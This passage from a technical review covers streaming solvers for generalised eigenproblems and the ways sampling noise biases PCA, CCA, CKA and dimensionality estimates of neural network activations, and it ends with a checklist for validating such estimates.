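This does not work for the penalties, which divide each earlier vector vⱼ by √(vⱼᵀBvⱼ). That divisor differs from one earlier vector to the next, so dropping it would change the direction of the step. The solver instead keeps a running estimate of Bvⱼ,

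[Bvⱼ] ← [Bvⱼ] + γ(B_t vⱼ − [Bvⱼ]),

where the brackets mark the stored estimate and γ sets how quickly it changes. As vⱼ settles, the estimate approaches the true Bvⱼ, and the solver can divide by √(vⱼᵀ[Bvⱼ]) with little bias. It replaces vⱼᵀ[Bvⱼ] with a small positive number if noise makes it too small or negative. The running estimates double the memory needed for the vectors.

Earlier streaming methods took on the order of d²k operations per step to learn k vectors in d dimensions. Gemp and colleagues reduce the time per step to the order of dk, but only with a separate machine for every combination of vector and input in the batch. For 1,024 vectors and batches of 2,048 inputs, that would be about 2.1 million machines. The same paper gives a more practical figure of bdk operations, where b is the batch size, which is fewer than d²k whenever b is smaller than d. With 116,736 dimensions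 and the same batch size, it is 57 times fewer.

### CCA of whole networks

Gemp and colleagues used this solver to compare the activations of convolutional networks during training on CIFAR-10 with their final activations. They looked for 1,024 pairs of directions. Morcos and colleagues had previously made such comparisons one layer at a time.

| Approximate size of problem | Activations compared | Time per step |
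|---|---|---|
| 10³ dimensions | Last convolutional layer and dense layer, 1,024 units per network state | 4.7 ms |
| 10⁵ dimensions | All three convolutional layers and dense layer, 58,368 units per network state | 30.2 ms |
| 10⁶ dimensions | Not described | Not given |

The main text reports eight TPU chips, while the appendix lists eight devices on four chips. On the two smaller problems, the program spent nearly all its time computing activations and sending them to the solver, so these times show little about the solver. At 30.2 milliseconds per step, the ten million steps listed in the settings would take about three and a half days.

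Only the smallest problem allowed an exact check. The solver recovered the correct subspace almost exactly, with a subspace error of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this subspace was easy to identify because it included every canonical pair. The eigenvalues of CCA come in pairs, ρ and −ρ, so a problem with 1,024 units on each side has at most 1,024 positive eigenvalues, and the leading 1,024 eigenvectors cover them all. The check therefore did not test whether the solver could pick out the most correlated pairs.

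The larger problems also have more units than CIFAR-10 has training images, so exact CCA can give perfect correlations. Unless the images were varied during training, which would increase the number of distinct inputs, any correlations below 1 must come from regularisation or a solver that has not converged. The experiment shows that the computation is feasible at this size, but it is much weaker evidence about how similar the networks are.

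Stopping a solver before it converges can still give a more useful result than the exact solution. In another test, Gemp and colleagues separated three mixed signals by solving a generalised eigenproblem. The exact solution fitted noise in the sample and distorted one signal, while their solver recovered all three cleanly. When they ran the solver for 100 times as many iterations with a tenth of the step size, it reached the exact solution and produced similar distortions.

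### Gen-Oja and an objective without constraints

Gen-Oja, which came out before EigenGame, solves Av = λBv for the leading vector only. It keeps a second vector w and repeats two updates:

w ← w − α(B_t w − A_t v)

v ← v + βw, rescaled to length one.

If v stayed still, w would on average settle at B⁻¹Av, the solution of Bw = Av. The second update is then a step of Oja's rule for the matrix B⁻¹A, although the solver never inverts B. For this to work, v must change much more slowly than w. Bhatia and colleagues make α shrink like 1/log t and β like 1/t, and prove that the squared error after n inputs falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Their bound grows with the inverse square of the eigengap, so if the gap is half as large, guaranteeing the same error takes about four times as many inputs.

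On simulated data with 20 dimensions, Gen-Oja was about ten times as fast as the best version of a method that takes many steps on w before each step on v. Convergence became arbitrarily slow if the constant in the step size β was too small. Taking larger steps and averaging the results made the choice of constant less important.

Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells (2023), in *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA*, avoid ratios and rescaling altogether. For a matrix U whose k columns are the vectors, they minimise

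tr(−2UᵀAU + (UᵀBU)²).

The case of a single vector v shows why this works. If s = vᵀBv and λ = vᵀAv / vᵀBv, the objective is −2λs + s². For a fixed direction with positive λ, the objective is lowest at s = λ, where it equals −λ². The direction with the largest λ therefore gives the overall minimum. The squared term is a product of two averages, so two independent batches give an unbiased estimate, and any standard optimiser can minimise the objective. Every local minimum is a global minimum, but the objective determines only the subspace, so finding individual canonical pairs takes a further k by k decomposition.

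In tests with batches of 5 to 100 inputs and one pass over the data, this method captured more of the available correlation than EigenGame at every batch size. EigenGame did especially badly with small batches. Chapman and colleagues attribute part of the difference from earlier EigenGame results to preprocessing, because Gemp and colleagues had first simplified the data with PCA. The comparison is therefore most relevant to running CCA on raw activations.

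Chapman and colleagues also used a laptop to run partial least squares, a related method, on 582,565 genetic variants and 82 brain measurements from 33,333 people. Partial least squares maximises covariance instead of correlation, so B becomes the identity. This avoids the problem of having too few inputs for the number of columns, but like CKA, the method gives more weight to directions with high variance.

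### What the convergence proofs cover

| Solver | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Oja's rule | Leading eigenvector | Error falls like 1/n if there is an eigengap |
| EigenGame | k ordered eigenvectors | Finite number of steps, using all the data and learning one vector at a time |
| EigenGame Unloaded | k ordered eigenvectors | Converges in the limit with minibatches |
| EigenGame for Av = λBv | k ordered eigenvectors | Converges in the limit using all the data; partial proof for minibatches |
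| Gen-Oja | Leading generalised eigenvector | Error falls roughly like 1/n |
| Chapman and colleagues' method | k-dimensional subspace | No false local minima; polynomial time under certain conditions |

Researchers cannot use a guarantee of convergence in the limit to decide when to stop. The finite bound for the original EigenGame is hardly more useful, because it contains the square of (k − 1)!, and (k − 1)! is about 8 × 10³³ for k = 32 vectors. The bound also applies to the version that learns one vector at a time, whereas the ResNet-200 run updated all 32 at once. Actual runs are far faster than the bound suggests, so the evidence that they work comes from experiments.

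Small eigengaps slow all the solvers that return individual eigenvectors. The proofs for the EigenGame family require distinct eigenvalues, but in one test with ten equal eigenvalues, the original version still found the other 40 eigenvectors. In a slowly falling spectrum, later eigenvalues are usually closer together, so their eigenvectors take longer to learn.

Errors also pass from earlier vectors to later ones, because each penalty relies on the earlier vectors being correct. For the generalised problem, Gemp and colleagues prove that an angular error of ε in one vector can cause an error on the order of √ε in a later one. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.0001 radians could grow to 0.01 in the next vector and 0.1 in the one after that. This is an upper bound, but an experiment with the three mixed signals shows that the problem can occur. When the researchers learned the vectors one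 at a time and stopped training each one once its eigenvalue was within 0.1 of the true value, the third never reached that accuracy. They got better results by learning all three together.

Communication between machines can also slow the solver. In the ResNet-200 run, each vector was about 80 MB at four bytes per number, so a machine that received the other 31 at every step would take in about 2.5 GB per step. Fast links between TPUs make this manageable, but Gemp and colleagues still describe communication as a bottleneck for the generalised version.

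### Language models

Published decompositions of language-model activations tend to treat each layer separately. For example, *ICA Lens* (2026) applies independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose scores are least like a bell curve. It collects one million residual-stream activations from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and fits each layer separately. The Meena analysis also used a single 2,560-dimensional embedding per example instead of joining layers.

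A streaming solver is less useful for a single residual stream, because the covariance matrix is small. It is more useful for joined MLP layers, large sets of autoencoder features, or components that researchers want to follow during training.

Massive activations would make a whole-model analysis hard to interpret. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran PCA on every layer of Pythia-160M, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. In layers 3 to 7, the first component explained 91 to 93 percent of the variance, and the second explained less than 1 percent. In three untrained copies of the model, the first component never explained much more than 5 percent. If researchers joined the layers without rescaling them, the tokens with massive activations would probably determine the whole model's first component too.

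Extreme tokens would also make learning slower and noisier. In layer 4, the first eigenvalue is about 126 times the second, so a step size that multiplies the first component by 1.8 per step would multiply the second by only 1.006. If each article had one extreme token, only about one in six random batches of 128 tokens would include one, so the estimated covariance would change sharply from batch to batch. Removing the extreme tokens before the activations reach the solver would avoid much of this.

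## How many activations a reliable estimate needs

Even a perfect solver finds only the eigenvectors of the recorded activations, but researchers usually want conclusions about inputs in general, such as all English text. A sample can give a poor estimate of the eigenvectors for those inputs even if it contains more activations than the layer has units.

### Eigenvalues spread by sampling noise

Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, so all d eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix are 1. In a sample of n independent inputs, some directions vary a little more than this by chance and others a little less. Because the decomposition looks for extremes, the largest estimated eigenvalues are too high and the smallest too low. When n and d are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law of 1967 puts the nonzero estimates between

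(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))².

The table applies the law to 4,096 dimensions. It also gives the participation ratio and effective rank that researchers would compute from the estimates. Both should be 4,096.

| Independent samples | Estimated eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3,072 zeros, the rest 1.00 to 9.00 | 819 | 904 |
| 8,192 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 2,731 | 3,190 |
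| 40,960 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 3,724 | 3,896 |
| 409,600 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 4,055 | 4,076 |

With 8,192 samples, the largest estimated eigenvalue is 34 times the smallest, although the true eigenvalues are all equal. A plot of the estimates would show a steady decline that comes entirely from noise.

When one direction has a larger variance and all the others still have variance 1, its eigenvalue stands out from the noise only if its true variance exceeds 1 + √(d/n), which is 1.71 with 8,192 samples. Even for a direction with variance 3, the estimated eigenvalue is about 3.75 and the estimated eigenvector is about 33 degrees off.

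### Dimension counts from small samples

The bias in the participation ratio has a simple source. The sum of squared eigenvalues in its denominator equals the average squared dot product over all pairs of centred rows, including each row paired with itself. These self-pairs give large values whatever the spectrum, and they make up 1/n of all pairs. If the rows have similar lengths, the result is

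1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/n + 1/PR(true).

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation with a third term, 1/Q, for studies that record only Q units from a much larger population. Without that term, if the true dimensionality is 100, the estimate is about 33 with 50 inputs and about 91 with 1,000. Using the same number of inputs for every model preserves their order but shrinks the differences between them. With 100 inputs, true values of 100 and 1,000 give estimates of 50 and 91.

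The corrected estimator of the participation ratio leaves out every term in which the same input or unit occurs twice. A small bias remains because the estimator divides one estimate by another. In simulations with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimates stayed close to 50 over wide ranges in the number of inputs and units.

They also tested the method on Llama 3, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected estimate hardly changed with the number of sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low but followed the same broad pattern across layers, rising towards the middle and then falling. Correcting for units made almost no difference, because the researchers had recorded all 4,096 of them.

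Entropy-based effective rank is harder to correct. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) shows that the estimate's bias is generally downward and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but also depends on the whole spectrum, so two layers with the same true effective rank can have different biases. For r equal eigenvalues and Gaussian data, the estimate is too low by about (r² − 1)/(2n), which is about 5 for a true rank of 100 and 1,000 samples.

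### Stable subspaces and unstable vectors

The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far sampling noise can rotate the eigenvectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs a gap only between the true eigenvalues. For the subspace that the first k eigenvectors span, *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states it as

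sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

Here θ is the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces, and ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the largest error in the estimated variance along any direction. The angle is at most about twice this error divided by the eigengap.

With 409,600 samples in 4,096 dimensions, the covariance error is about 0.21. If one direction has variance 2 and the rest have variance 1, the estimate of that direction has a worst-case error bound of 25 degrees, but the typical error is about 8 degrees.

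A subspace can be stable even if the individual eigenvectors in it are not, because the only gap that matters is the one between its eigenvalues and the rest. Suppose the true eigenvalues are 5, 4.9 and 1, and the covariance error is 0.1. The gap between the first two is 0.1, so the bound on the sine for the first eigenvector is 2, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1. The gap between the second and third is 3.9, so the plane of the first two eigenvectors is at most 3 degrees off. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the original theorem concerns subspaces in order to avoid problems with repeated eigenvalues.

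Even the subspace spanned by the top eigenvectors is unreliable when there are too few samples. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) computed gradient covariance matrices for one model with 7 billion parameters and two with 14 billion, separately on two disjoint sets of 200 text prefixes. In each set, the top 128 eigenvectors accounted for about 99 percent of the variance. But the top 128 from the first set accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variance in the second, not far above the 2.5 to 3 percent expected from random directions.

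The 99 percent is less impressive given that 200 prefixes produce at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues. Even if all 200 were equal, the top 128 would account for 64 percent of the total. Bell links concentrated spectra to newer architectures and longer training, but the three models above 99 percent were the ones measured with 200 prefixes, while the smaller models, at 53 to 67 percent, were measured with 2,000. Sample size could explain much of this difference.

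### Tokens from the same text

The formulas above assume independent samples, but tokens from one text share a topic, an author and a style. Suppose each text has m tokens, and the scores of any two of them along some direction have correlation ρ. For estimating the variance of roughly Gaussian scores, n tokens are then worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

independent ones.

Half a million tokens, taken as 500 tokens from each of 1,000 texts, are equivalent to only about 1,230 independent samples for a direction that mainly tracks topic (ρ = 0.9) and about 83,000 for one that tracks grammar (ρ = 0.1). Taking five tokens from each of 100,000 texts instead would raise the figure for the topic direction to about 118,000. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using one token from each of 15,000 texts.

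### Rare concepts

A large corpus can contain too few examples of a concept for PCA to detect it. Suppose a concept occurs at one token in 10,000 and shifts the activation by a distance of 10 along some direction, while the variance from everything else is 1 in every direction. The concept adds about 10²/10,000 = 0.01 to the variance along its direction. With n independent tokens in d dimensions, PCA can detect the concept only if 0.01 exceeds √(d/n), which takes about 41 million tokens when d is 4,096.

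A million tokens would contain about 100 examples. That is too few for PCA but enough for a researcher who has labels, because the difference of means would have a cosine similarity of about 0.84 with the true direction.

The concept may also be missing from the sample. If one text in 10,000 mentions it, a random sample of 10,000 texts has a 37 percent chance of containing no example, even if those texts total millions of tokens.

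### Canonical correlations between unrelated data

CCA searches for the best-matching directions in two sets of activations, so it also finds chance matches. Over n inputs, the activations of two layers with K and M units span subspaces of an n-dimensional space. These subspaces must overlap if K + M is greater than n, just as two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) points out that the largest K + M − n correlations then equal 1 whatever the true relationship. With 500 units in each layer and 800 inputs, 200 correlations equal 1.

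More inputs reduce these correlations slowly. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review, covers the theory for Gaussian data. If two unrelated sets have K dimensions each and n samples, with n at least 2K, the largest correlation between them is close to 2√(r(1 − r)), where r = K/n.

| Independent samples | 500 dimensions per set | 50 dimensions per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
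| 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

This is another reason to reduce each layer to a few principal components first, as SVCCA does.

Chance correlations can also hide real ones. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) proves that if a true correlation is below a certain threshold, the largest sample correlation is no higher than noise alone would produce. With 500 dimensions per set and 2,000 samples, the threshold is about 0.58. A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.88, barely above the 0.87 that noise alone would produce.

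Ridge regularisation reduces this overfitting, but researchers still need new inputs to measure how much remains. On 2,000 new inputs, the scores along two unrelated directions usually have a correlation within 0.05 of zero.

### Chance similarity in CKA

CKA, which compares the similarities between inputs in two layers, also has a chance level above zero. For two unrelated layers with participation ratios γ₁ and γ₂, it is roughly

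1 / √((1 + n/γ₁)(1 + n/γ₂)).

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives nearly the same formula for random matrices, with the number of units in place of the participation ratio. Two random matrices with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units have a CKA of about 0.80. Real activations usually have more concentrated spectra. If both participation ratios were 32, the chance CKA would be only 0.03, so the width of a layer alone does not determine the bias.

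Murphy and colleagues used CKA to compare two image networks with recordings of human brain activity. Uncorrected CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Shuffling the real recordings so that they no longer matched the images reduced the score only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA, which removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself, was zero for random and shuffled data. When the recordings were matched to the correct images, it was slightly positive for fMRI but still zero for MEG.

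*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found the same problem in language model activations. Adding noise or shuffling the inputs increased uncorrected CKA but not debiased CKA.

Debiased CKA can still be too low if researchers record only some of the units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shortfall grows with the participation ratio. If two identical representations each have a participation ratio of 200 and researchers record a different random sample of 100 units from each, the expected score is about 0.33 instead of 1. The paper's estimator corrects for the limited sampling of both inputs and units. This correction matters most for brain recordings, but also for anyone who saves only some of a network's units to reduce storage.

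### Do models converge on similar representations?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh et al. (2024), holds that as models improve, their representations converge, even between models of images and models of text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested how much of the evidence could be due to chance, comparing 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Larger models tend to have wider layers, which can raise chance similarity. They also tend to have more layers, which gives more opportunities for a high score when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers.

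To correct for both, they shuffled the captions, applied the same shuffle to every layer and again took the best score. If τ is the 95th percentile of these shuffled scores, an observed score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ.

After this correction, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For agreement on each input's ten nearest neighbours, it was still about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on overall geometry. But a correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, so the correction weakens the evidence for convergence in overall geometry without eliminating it.

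Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether ten neighbours among 1,024 images count as local structure, since they make up the nearest 1 percent. When they searched 15 million images and captions instead, agreement on the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement on the nearest 1 percent stayed stable.

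They also compared how models rank the distances between ImageNet photographs, giving the language models long written descriptions of the photographs. The correlation between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, with only the first three eigenvectors of each representation, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The first three account for about 80 percent of the weight in CKA, so disagreement in the remaining eigenvectors has little effect on CKA.

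You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that convergence extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all inputs by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction for chance, all 204 model pairs shared more links than expected, and more capable models tended to share more. But this network always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This helps explain why the new score had a rank correlation of 0.97 with neighbour agreement.

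Requiring similar distances weakened the result. The score fell to 35 percent of its original value when a 10 percent difference in a link's length reduced the link's weight by about 60 percent. Stricter requirements also flattened the trend with model size.

Vision and language models agree on broad groupings much more than expected by chance, but there is little evidence that they converge on the same distances or fine details. The main results of You and colleagues and of Gröger and colleagues come from the same 1,024 images, so they don't independently confirm each other, although both groups found similar patterns with video.

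### Checking an estimate

Researchers can check most results in this family without knowing the true covariance matrix:

1. **Compare two halves.** Divide the data by text, not by token, and decompose each half separately. Measure how much of the second half's variance the first half's components explain. Compare this with the share that the second half's own components explain, and with the share for random directions. If individual components differ but the subspaces agree, interpret only the subspace.
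2. **Test correlations on new inputs.** Use one part of the data to choose the number of components and the ridge strength, and to fit CCA. Compute the correlations on another part, again keeping each text in one part only.
3. **Build a shuffled baseline.** For CCA or CKA, shuffle which inputs correspond and repeat the whole analysis, including any search for the best layer. If there are several tokens per text, shuffle whole texts of equal length, because Gröger and colleagues' guarantees do not hold if the shuffle breaks up related samples. Shuffling rows has no effect on PCA of a single layer, so shuffle each column separately instead.
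4. **Vary the sample size.** Repeat the analysis with a quarter, half and all of the texts, and see whether the result levels off. For the participation ratio, plotting 1/PR against 1/n should give roughly a straight line, which meets the vertical axis at the reciprocal of the true value. Estimates of 67 from 200 inputs and 80 from 400, for example, point to a true value of about 100.
5. **Use a second dataset.** Repeat the analysis on a different kind of text or image. Components can be stable across random samples of Wikipedia and still change on source code, because resampling one corpus cannot reveal what that corpus lacks.
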